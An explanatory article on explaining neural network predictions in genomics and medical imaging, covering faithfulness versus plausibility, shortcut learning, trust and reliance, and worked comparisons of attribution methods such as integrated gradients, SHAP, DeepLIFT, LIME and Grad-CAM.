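# Explaining neural network predictions in genomics and healthcare: faithfulness and clinical trust

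## What is an explanation of a prediction, and when is it faithful?

Neural networks are computer models that learn to make predictions from examples. In genomics, they predict how a cell will use a stretch of DNA. In healthcare, they predict a diagnosis or an outcome from an X-ray, a scan or a patient's record. A network computes its prediction using a very large set of learned numbers that mean little to people, so researchers have built tools to work out which parts of the input drove the prediction. The output of such a tool is an explanation. It might be a score for every letter of the DNA or a coloured map over the X-ray. The field is called explainable AI or interpretable machine learning. An explanation can be wrong about the model even when the prediction is correct, and a wrong explanation can still look sensible to a doctor or a biologist.

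A mid-1990s project on pneumonia is a standard example of why people want explanations of predictions. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how the project trained several kinds of model on past patients to predict who would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of patient features. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor; guessing gets 0.5.) A less accurate model consisted of readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

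Caruana recalls in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that when the team asked doctors about the rule, they thought it was probably a true pattern in the data, even though they consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia. Pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than those without asthma. A hospital that used the rule to decide admissions would have sent home patients whose low risk depended on hospital care.

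Caruana and colleagues inferred that the neural network had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They reasoned that if the rule-based model had picked up the pattern, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too", though in slides for a later keynote Caruana (2017) wrote only that the network "probably did". The inference is a good one, since logistic regression learned the same pattern, but nobody confirmed it by finding the rule inside the network. Test accuracy could not have settled the matter. The test patients had received the same aggressive care as the training patients, so the asthma rule made predictions for them more accurate.

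The team could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs and retraining. They dropped the network because they could not list the other rules of this kind that it might contain. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive treatment, and the network might have learned that pregnancy is protective. The team used logistic regression instead, where they could see the asthma weight and change it.

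Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and fitted a model that is both flexible and readable. It adds up one curve per feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here *p* is the predicted probability of death and each *f* is a graph that a doctor can inspect. A term worth +1 multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The asthma term was negative again. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain were also negative, which had gone unnoticed in the 1990s project. The suspected cause is again earlier and more aggressive care. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than that of every other model tried on that dataset.

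Whether such a model is wrong depends on what it is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the unedited version is correct for actuarial use but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to asthmatic patients under the usual care, which the data already reflect. A doctor deciding whether to give that care needs to know how patients would do with and without it.

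### A model that reads DNA and a model that reads X-rays

DNA is a sequence of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. Transcription factors are proteins that bind to DNA and turn the activity of genes up or down. Each one binds to a motif, a short pattern of letters that allows some variation. Biologists usually write a motif as a table of how much each letter matters at each position. A genetic variant is a place where one person's DNA differs from a reference sequence, by a changed letter or by a small insertion or deletion. A variant that breaks a motif, or creates a new one, can change how active a gene is without changing the gene's own sequence.

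Programmers feed DNA to a network as a table with one row per position and one column per letter. For example, *iPro-CSAF*, a network that finds the start regions of genes, encodes A as (1,0,0,0), C as (0,1,0,0), and so on. From such a table, a network predicts laboratory measurements, such as how strongly a given transcription factor binds at each point. AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind model, takes about a million letters at once and predicts 5,930 such measurements for human DNA (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*).

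A user estimates a variant's effect by running the model on the reference sequence and on the variant sequence, then subtracting one output from the other. For example, the AlphaGenome paper examines a tiny insertion linked to a form of leukaemia, which the model predicts will increase the activity of the cancer gene *TAL1*, about 7,500 letters away. An explanation of this prediction would have to identify which letters around the insertion it depends on. Avsec and colleagues looked for these letters with in silico mutagenesis, which changes each letter in turn and records how the output changes. They compared the result with a published motif for the transcription factor Myb.

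The medical counterpart takes a chest X-ray, represented as a grid of brightness values, and returns a probability for each of several findings, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this work to ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. CheXNet, a network trained on it, detected pneumonia with an AUC of 0.768, against 0.71 for radiologists. Software labeled the images by searching radiologists' written reports for keywords, and the labels contain errors. A model trained on such labels learns to predict what a report mentioned, which is close to, but not the same as, whether the patient has the disease.

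### Explaining afterwards, or building a readable model

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a prediction, produced by a separate method after the model is trained. It usually consists of attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. The method computes them from the network's internal gradients or by altering the input. Attributions drawn as colours over an image make a heat map. The alternative is a model that people can read by design, like the sum of curves above or a short decision tree. In *Applying interpretable machine learning in computational biology*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) group both kinds together and note that post-hoc methods are more widely used, largely because they work on an existing model. Post-hoc methods are also more widely used in radiology.

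The line between the two is not always clear. Some networks contain "attention" weights, which set how strongly each part of the input influences the processing of the others. Many researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on that. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) conclude that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" should have to pass the same tests as claims about any other explanation. This claim is easy to defend for the pneumonia model, because the values in its graphs add up to exactly the prediction, but a network with only some readable parts needs further evidence to support it.

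Explanations also differ in whether they cover one prediction or a whole model. The same paper by Caruana and colleagues describes a second model, with over 4,000 terms, that predicts which patients will be back in hospital within 30 days. For one patient, whose predicted probability was 0.93, the biggest contributions were 0.31 for 40 past hospital visits and 0.30 for 19 inpatient stays in the previous year. These contributions explain one prediction, while the full set of graphs explains the model by showing the curve for every feature across its whole range. The asthma rule was found in a whole-model explanation. Doctors who see explanations one case at a time could miss such a rule, because an explanation for a patient without asthma would give no hint of it. People also build whole-model explanations by pooling many single-case ones, but any errors in the single cases carry over.

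Neither scope of explanation identifies what causes an outcome in the patient's body. For example, the readmission model associates high doses of certain cancer drugs with return to hospital. This is more likely because those patients have cancers that respond badly to treatment than because the drugs cause readmission, but Caruana and colleagues leave that judgement to the medical expert.

### Faithful and plausible

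Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. They wrote about language models, but both definitions apply unchanged to predictions from DNA and X-rays. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a network trained to imitate human-written explanations will produce plausible text, but nothing in its training ties that text to what the predicting model computed.

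They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. Even an expert's approval therefore measures only plausibility. They use a hypothetical example to show that better decisions by users do not establish faithfulness either. Suppose a method highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept the answers with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights are completely unfaithful to how the model works.

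Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies the model, so it must leave something out, and a critic can nearly always find an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg think the search for a perfectly faithful method is hopeless and would rather know when a method is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input. That seems right for medicine, where a hospital needs to know whether heat maps are faithful enough for collapsed lungs on its own scanners and doesn't need a general theorem.

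Both properties are separate from whether the model is right about the world, but even careful authors confuse them with it. Chen and colleagues first define faithfulness as the match between an explanation and the model's mechanisms, but later describe assessing it by comparing the explanation with "real data or expert knowledge", which is a different comparison. If a DNA model has learned to predict binding from some quirk of the experiment, a faithful explanation will point to the quirk and so fail a check against known motifs. That check tests faithfulness only where there is independent evidence that the model uses the motif.

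Such a quirk is called a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. In biology and medicine, a shortcut typically relies on a feature that predicts the label in the available data but has no real connection to the biology or the disease. Asthma is a borderline case because it does affect pneumonia, but in the opposite direction to the one the models learned.

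### One X-ray, four cases

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. On an X-ray, the visible sign is the displaced edge of the lung. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and also shows up on the X-ray. According to the radiology review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), models for pneumothorax have relied on the drain.

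Suppose an X-ray shows a collapsed lung and a drain, and two models correctly answer "pneumothorax". Model A's answer depends on the edge of the lung, while Model B's depends on the drain. Each answer comes with a heat map that may or may not be faithful.

| | Faithful heat map | Unfaithful heat map |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A** (uses the lung edge) | Marks the lung edge. It looks good, and the model is sound. | Marks the drain. It looks bad, and the hospital may reject a sound model. |
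| **Model B** (uses the drain) | Marks the drain. It looks bad, and it exposes the shortcut. | Marks the lung edge. It looks good, and it hides the shortcut. |

These four cases produce only two different pictures. A radiologist who sees colour along the lung edge cannot tell from the map whether the model is sound and the map faithful, or the model relies on a shortcut and the map is unfaithful. Knowing that the prediction was correct doesn't help, because both models gave the correct answer.

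The bottom right cell is the dangerous one because Model B is likely to miss the patients who most need an alarm. Their collapsed lungs haven't been treated yet, so they have no drain, but people would still find the model's heat maps reassuring. The review calls this kind of failure "arguably more concerning" than a faithful map of a shortcut, because nobody can tell it from a good explanation by inspection. Jacovi and Goldberg make a similar point about a judge who reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

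The faithful map of the drain, by contrast, is useful even though it reveals a flaw in the model. A developer who sees it can blank out the drain and see how the score changes, or test the model only on untreated patients, and then retrain it. The developer can spot the flaw because people can recognise a drain and know it is not a disease. Shortcuts are harder to recognise in DNA. When an explanation marks letters that match no known motif, the model may have found a shortcut, the explanation may be unfaithful, or the letters may belong to a real motif that nobody has described.

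### Trust and reliance

Explanations are often meant to make doctors trust a model, but "trust" can mean several things. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that draws on aviation, shipping and laboratory work, defines it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust makes reliance more likely but doesn't determine it, since reliance is a behaviour, in this case whether the doctor takes the model's advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that people may rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, whatever they think of it.

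Overreliance means accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured these errors directly and warns that trust ratings do not show whether people relied on the AI in the right cases. Nearly all of those experiments used novices, so their results may not transfer to radiologists.

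Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do, overtrust when it exceeds that, and distrust when it falls short. A doctor needs more than trust that matches the system's average accuracy. Suppose an AI is right on 90 X-rays out of 100 and the radiologist knows it. If she accepts all its answers, she accepts ten errors. If she rejects ten at random, on average she rejects nine correct answers and one wrong one. For medical decisions, calibrated trust has to work case by case, so that she relies on the AI when it is likely to be right and not when it is likely to be wrong. To do that, she needs a signal that differs between the right and wrong answers. An explanation might provide one, but a heat map that looks convincing on all 100 images can't, and it may well make her more willing to accept the wrong answers.

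*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and two colleagues, 2020) adds the condition that trust is warranted if the model's actual quality causes it. The proposed test is to make the model worse and see whether people's trust falls. A track record can earn warranted trust without any explanation, much as a doctor can earn it through years of correct diagnoses. For trust based on the model's reasoning to be warranted, the user must understand the model's true reasoning, which takes a faithful explanation, and that reasoning must agree with what the user already considers sound. If a heat map would look the same whatever the model computed, trust that rests on it fails the test, even when the model is Model A and its advice is good. This trust does the radiologist no harm until the hospital replaces Model A with a worse model and the heat maps stay the same.

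## How do attribution methods compute importance, and why do they disagree?

Two attribution methods can give very different scores for the same prediction by the same model. For example, Chen and colleagues cite work on gene-activity data in which different methods picked different top genes for telling tissues apart. This is often because each method computes a different quantity, not because one of them made an error. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, most of these quantities are the same once the user has chosen a baseline. Neural networks are not linear, so the quantities differ.

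### Two toy models

Two very small models show how this happens. Suppose a stretch of DNA has two binding sites for a transcription factor. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the first site is intact and 0 if a mutation has destroyed it, and define $x_2$ in the same way for the second site. In the redundant model, either site is enough to switch on a gene:

$$f = \min(1,\ x_1 + x_2)$$

In the joint model, the gene needs both sites:

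$$f = x_1 x_2$$

The sequence to explain has both sites intact, so the input is (1,1), and both models predict an activity of 1. A baseline is the reference input from which a method measures contributions. Here it is (0,0), a sequence with both sites destroyed, for which both models predict 0. The task is to score each site's contribution to the rise from 0 to 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network equivalent to the redundant model to show where simple methods fail.

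### Changing one part at a time

In silico mutagenesis, which Avsec and colleagues used on AlphaGenome, is the most direct method. The score for replacing the letter at position $i$ with another letter $b$ is the resulting drop in the output:

$$s_{i,b} = f(x) - f(x^{i \to b})$$

Each position has three alternative letters, so a sequence of 200 letters takes 600 extra runs. AlphaGenome's full input of a million letters would take three million, so a user normally mutates only a short window. Occlusion applies the same idea to images. The user covers a patch of the X-ray with grey, runs the model again and records how much the prediction drops. The result depends on the size of the patch and what fills it, both of which the user has to choose.

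In the redundant model, destroying site 1 leaves the output unchanged at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so site 1 scores 0. By symmetry, site 2 also scores 0, even though the prediction depends only on these two sites. In the joint model, destroying either site lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each site scores 1 and the scores add up to twice the prediction.

Both results are valid. Mutagenesis shows what happens when one part changes and everything else stays the same, which is what a geneticist wants to know about a patient with a single variant. If the model is right about the redundant sites, losing one of them does not reduce the patient's gene activity.

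Mutating both redundant sites together would reveal them, because the output would then fall from 1 to 0, but it is hard to know which pairs to try. A 200-letter sequence has 179,100 double mutants, and the number grows rapidly as mutations are added, which is why *Visualizing complex feature interactions and feature sharing in genomic deep neural networks* concludes that single-letter mutagenesis misses interactions between letters.

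### Gradients, and gradients along a path

The gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes when input $i$ changes by a tiny amount. Standard software computes the gradients for all inputs in one backward pass through the network, so a gradient map costs far less than mutagenesis. Users often multiply each gradient by the value of the input:

$$s_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

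Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, motivate this product by analogy with linear models, where people inspect each weight times its input. At (1,1), $x_1 + x_2$ is well above 1, so the redundant model is flat and its gradient is 0 for both sites. In the joint model, the gradient for site 1 equals $x_2$, which is 1, and the gradient for site 2 is also 1.

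These scores match those from mutagenesis, but gradients can also mislead where mutagenesis does not. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a unit that outputs max(0, *x* − 10). When *x* rises just above 10, the output stays close to 0, but gradient times input jumps from 0 to just over 10.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, avoids the flat region by starting from the baseline $x'$. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the total change in that input:

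$$s_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the toy models, both sites have the value α at each point on the line. In the redundant model, the gradient for each site is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5. In the joint model, the gradient for each site is α, which rises evenly from 0 to 1 and also averages 0.5. Each site therefore scores 0.5 in both models.

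The scores add up to 1, the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction. The total equals this difference for any differentiable model, so users can check the arithmetic. Software approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total to within 5% of the difference. They recommend adding steps if the error is larger.

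### Passing differences back through the network

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, needs only one backward pass. It runs the network on the baseline and on the input and notes how much each internal unit changed. It then works back from the output, dividing each unit's change among the units that feed it. For a unit with a single input, the credit per unit of change in that input is the multiplier:

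$$m = \frac{\Delta\,\text{output}}{\Delta\,\text{input}}$$

Multipliers combine across layers as derivatives do, but they describe the full change from the baseline instead of an infinitesimal one. This version is called the Rescale rule.

A network can compute the redundant model as $f = 1 - h$, where $h = \max(0,\ 1 - x_1 - x_2)$. Between the baseline and the input, $1 - x_1 - x_2$ goes from 1 to −1, a change of −2, while $h$ goes from 1 to 0, a change of −1. The multiplier is the ratio of these changes, 0.5. Each site contributes −1 to the change in $1 - x_1 - x_2$, and therefore −0.5 to the change in $h$ and +0.5 to the change in $f$. For the joint model, a network could use $\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which equals $x_1 x_2$ when both inputs are 0 or 1, and the same steps give each site 0.5.

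The scores depend on how the network carries out the computation as well as on what it outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of two networks that return the same output for every possible input:

$$\max\big(0,\ \max(0,x_1) - 1 - \max(0,x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \max\big(0,\ \max(0,x_1 - 1) - \max(0,x_2)\big)$$

At the input (3,1), with a baseline of (0,0), DeepLIFT gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for one network and 2 and −1 for the other. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. Sundararajan and colleagues consider DeepLIFT's behaviour a flaw and require "implementation invariance", meaning that networks with identical outputs should get identical attributions. But this requirement limits faithfulness, because a method that satisfies it can describe which inputs lead to which outputs but cannot distinguish two networks that reach the same outputs through different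 computations.

### Averaging over combinations

Shapley values come from the theory of how to divide a payment among people who cooperate. Take the features in some order, add them one at a time to the baseline, and credit each with the change it makes when it arrives. Then average over all orders. In the redundant model, whichever site comes first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing. Each site comes first in half the orders, so each gets 0.5. In the joint model the site that arrives second gets all the credit, and each again averages 0.5. In general,

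$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here *F* is the set of all features, *S* is a subset without feature *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only the features in *S* are present. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

A network needs a value for every input, so the user must decide how to fill in the features outside *S* when computing *v*(*S*). The user could set them to baseline values, take them from randomly chosen patients, or average over patients who match on the features in *S*. These choices give different scores when features are correlated, as they usually are in patient records. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines SHAP, the best-known version, by averaging over matching cases, but then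 simplifies the calculation by assuming that features are independent. The number of subsets doubles with each extra feature, so SHAP software relies on sampling or on shortcuts such as a modified DeepLIFT.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, once *v* is fixed, only Shapley values satisfy three reasonable properties, one of which is that the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients is the only single-path method that treats interchangeable inputs equally. The two methods can still disagree. Suppose a gene's activity equals the strength of the weaker of two sites, min($x_1$, $x_2$), with strengths of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the weaker site, because that site limits the output all along the line from the baseline. Shapley values give each site 0.5, because the output is 0 until both are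 present. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective". The theorems justify choosing one method only to someone who already accepts their conditions.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, also switches parts of the input on and off. For an X-ray, software divides the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random sets of patches, and records the model's output for each altered image. It then fits a simple linear model *g* to these outputs, giving more weight to images that are closer to the original:

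$$\min_{g}\ \sum_{z} e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2$$

*D* is the distance between the altered and original images, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The user limits how many patches *g* may include, and their weights in *g* are the explanation.

In the toy models, the scores depend heavily on the width σ. If all four combinations of sites have equal weight, the linear fit gives each site 0.5 in both models. If σ is so small that (0,0) has almost no weight, the fit passes through the other three points and reproduces the mutagenesis scores, 0 in the redundant model and 1 in the joint one. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear fit may be unfaithful where the model is strongly non-linear close to the input. They suggest measuring how well *g* fits the sampled outputs and showing this to the user.

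### Reading a network's internal activity

Grad-CAM is a common source of heat maps on medical images. It works on convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors over an image. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of coarse grids, $A^k$, each recording where one learned pattern appears. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score *y* over each grid to get a weight, then add up the weighted grids and discard negative values:

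$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

*Z* is the number of cells in a grid. The map shows where the image contains patterns that currently push the score up, and by design it omits evidence against the diagnosis. Selvaraju and colleagues used networks with 14 × 14 grids, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. If a chest drain runs close to the edge of a collapsed lung, a map this coarse may not show which of them the model used. Because the weights are gradients, two patterns that are redundant like those in the toy model could both get a weight of zero.

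Attention weights need no extra calculation, because the network computes them anyway. At each position *t* the network holds a list of numbers, $h_t$, that represents the input there. It turns a relevance score for each position into weights $\alpha_t$ that are positive and add up to 1, and passes on the weighted sum:

$$h = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

The weight $\alpha_t$ is how much of $h_t$ goes into the weighted sum. It doesn't measure how much the input at *t* affects the prediction, because $h_t$ may already contain information from neighbouring positions and other parts of the network may carry the same information.

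Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared the ranking of words by attention with the ranking by gradient on several text tasks, including detecting diabetes from hospital discharge notes. They used a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On the diabetes notes, the average correlation was 0.47 for one class and 0.38 for the other in a network that read the words in sequence, and 0.68 in a simpler network that processed each word separately. They could also often move the attention to quite different words without changing the prediction.

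*Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) objects to using such altered weights as evidence. On some of the datasets, a network with frozen attention weights did as well as one that learned them, so changing the weights there is weak evidence about attention that a network has learned and uses. The objection is fair, but anyone who presents attention as an explanation still has to show that it is one.

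Large DNA models have many layers, each with several sets of attention weights, and Chen and colleagues describe different ways of combining them. Enformer, which predicts gene activity from DNA, averages the weights over all sets and layers, while C.Origami, which predicts how DNA folds, averages them within each layer. These methods may highlight different DNA letters.

### Comparing the answers

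| Method | Question it answers | Redundant model | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| In silico mutagenesis, occlusion | What happens if only this part changes? | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Gradient × input | How sensitive is the output to a tiny change here, scaled by the input? | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | How much of the difference from the baseline builds up through this input along a straight line? | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
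| DeepLIFT | How much of that difference do the layer-by-layer rules pass back to this input? | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley values | What does adding this part change, on average over all orders? | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| LIME | What weight does this part get in a linear fit near the input? | 0 to 0.5 each, depending on width | 0.5 to 1 each, depending on width |

All of these numbers are correct. Mutagenesis distinguishes the two models but does not show that the redundant sites matter. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values identify the sites but give the same scores for both models, so a biologist who saw only those scores could not tell whether losing one site would do nothing or switch the gene off. The table omits Grad-CAM and attention because their scores depend on the network's internal layers, which the two formulas do not specify.

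Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that no attribution is "assumption-free". They want papers to report choices such as the baseline and the meaning of a missing feature along with the heat map. Chen and colleagues recommend running several methods, which is good advice if the methods measure different things. Agreement between integrated gradients and Shapley values is weaker support than it looks, because methods that satisfy the usual axioms tend to produce similar scores anyway (*Feature Attribution from First Principles*, 2025).

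### Why DNA needs a correction

Each DNA letter is encoded as four numbers that add up to 1, such as (1,0,0,0) for A. All the sets of four non-negative numbers with that sum form a flat shape called a simplex, and the letters are its corners. Training data exist only at these corners, but the gradient also describes moves that leave the simplex, such as raising all four numbers at once, which don't correspond to any DNA sequence.

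This makes part of the gradient arbitrary. Take a trained model *f* and add a term that is zero for every real sequence:

$$\tilde f(x) = f(x) + c\,(x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T - 1)$$

The new model makes exactly the same predictions for all DNA, so no test on real sequences could tell the two apart. Yet all four gradients at that position have moved by *c*, which can be any number at all. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove this component by subtracting the mean gradient over the four letters at each position *l*:

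$$G^{\text{corrected}}_{l,a} = G_{l,a} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{b} G_{l,b}$$

Suppose the gradients at a position are 5 for A, 4 for C, 4 for G and 3 for T. Subtracting their mean of 4 gives corrected values of 1, 0, 0 and −1. If the sequence has an A there, gradient times input falls from 5 to 1. The original score made the position look very important, although A is only slightly better there than the alternatives.

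Majdandzic and colleagues measured the angle between gradients and the simplex. In a network trained on artificial sequences with planted motifs, the angle was above 30° at about 20–40% of positions and above 60° at about 5–15%. Networks trained on real binding data gave similar figures. On the artificial data, where the right answer was known, the correction consistently brought the scores closer to it for all four gradient-based methods they tried. They recommend always applying the correction, but warn that it won't necessarily fix other kinds of noise. In silico mutagenesis doesn't need it, because every mutated sequence is a real sequence.

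Even with the correction, moving from A to C along the simplex passes through mixtures such as half A and half C, and the network never saw those in training either. The data fix the network's outputs at the two ends of the path but not between them. In the joint model, for example, a network that computed $x_1^2 x_2$ instead of $x_1 x_2$ would make the same predictions whenever each site is either intact or destroyed, because squaring changes neither 0 nor 1. Shapley values would stay at 0.5 each, but integrated gradients would change to two thirds for site 1 and one third for site 2, because the two functions differ at points that represent no sequence.

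### The choice of baseline

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" DNA has no obvious neutral sequence, so researchers use several different baselines.

Majdandzic and colleagues used a baseline of zeros at every position for integrated gradients. This baseline is easy to set up and represents the absence of any letter, but it lies off the simplex, as does every point on the line from it to a real sequence except the sequence itself. The scores therefore depend on a region where the network's behaviour is arbitrary.

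A baseline of average letter frequencies, such as 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 for A, C, G and T, is still not a real sequence, but it lies on the simplex. With integrated gradients, the changes in the four numbers at a position then add up to zero, so the arbitrary constant *c* cancels when the user adds up the four scores there.

Shuffled copies of the original sequence are real sequences, and the constant cancels for them too. Shrikumar and colleagues averaged DeepLIFT scores over several shuffles. A single shuffle is risky because it may contain a working site by chance. If the redundant model's baseline were (1,0) instead of (0,0), the model would already predict 1 at the baseline, so integrated gradients and Shapley values would give both sites a score of 0.

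A shuffled baseline also keeps the number of each letter the same, so the scores measure the effect of the letters' order. Suppose a model has learned a shortcut and predicts binding only from how many Gs and Cs a sequence contains. It would make the same prediction for the sequence and for every shuffle, so the attributions would add up to zero however confident the prediction was. A baseline with average letter frequencies could reveal the shortcut.

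Black is a common baseline for images. Sundararajan and colleagues used it to explain a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and the highlighted pixels seemed to be lesions. Black is a poor baseline for X-rays because integrated gradients multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, which gives any pixel that is already black a score of 0 even if the model relies on it. Air is dark on an X-ray, and the pocket of air in a collapsed lung is one of the signs radiologists look for.

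### What complete attributions cannot tell a user

Several methods satisfy an axiom called completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction.

$$\sum_i s_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. If a model predicts a risk of 0.8 and the baseline risk is 0.1, a feature with a score of 0.35 accounts for half of the difference. Gradient and mutagenesis scores need not add up to the difference, as in the joint model, where the two scores added up to 2.

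Many users take a positive score to mean that raising the feature would raise the prediction, or a score near zero to mean that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such conclusions can be no better than guesses. Their theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both conditions.

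The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of interest. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size are rich enough.

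Now suppose a user wants to decide between two hypotheses about the model near a patient's values, for instance that the predicted risk rises with blood pressure or that it falls. The user may apply any rule at all to the attribution scores. Let specificity be the rule's worst-case chance of being right when the risk rises, and sensitivity its worst-case chance of being right when the risk falls. Then

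$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip scores 0.5 on both and reaches this limit, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

An example with one feature shows why a score that satisfies completeness may not reveal a model's local behaviour. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. Completeness requires the score to equal *f*(1) − *f*(0). For *f* = *x*, the score is 1 and the output rises as *x* increases. For *f* = 4*x* − 3*x*², the score is also 1, but the slope at the input is −2, so the output falls as *x* increases from there. The score depends only on the outputs at the baseline and the input, so it doesn't tell the user how the output changes near the input, which is what they want to know. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any score and any local behaviour, some model in the family has both.

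This is a worst-case result, so attributions might be more reliable for networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, none of them medical. They checked whether each method could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature, within 10% of the feature's range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so they are weaker evidence about whole regions such as the edge of a lung.

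SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy the theorem's two axioms, and their scores are correct as shares of the difference from the baseline. The theorem shows that we can't reliably infer the model's behaviour near the input from those shares. Sarpong and Commey overstate this result when they describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove reliable for sufficiently small changes. It also leaves open whether some further restriction on the models or the training data would make that inference reliable.

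Their alternative is to decide what one wants to know and then test it by running the model on enough altered inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of cases in which a model reacts to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms, provided that the output cannot change too abruptly. The proof doesn't formally cover DNA, where each position has only four possible letters, but the toy models show the same failure there, with identical complete scores for sites that respond in opposite ways to a mutation. The approach takes far fewer runs on DNA, because a user who wants to know how the model responds to a change in one letter can try all three alternatives and get the exact answer.

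## How can an explanation be tested against the model?

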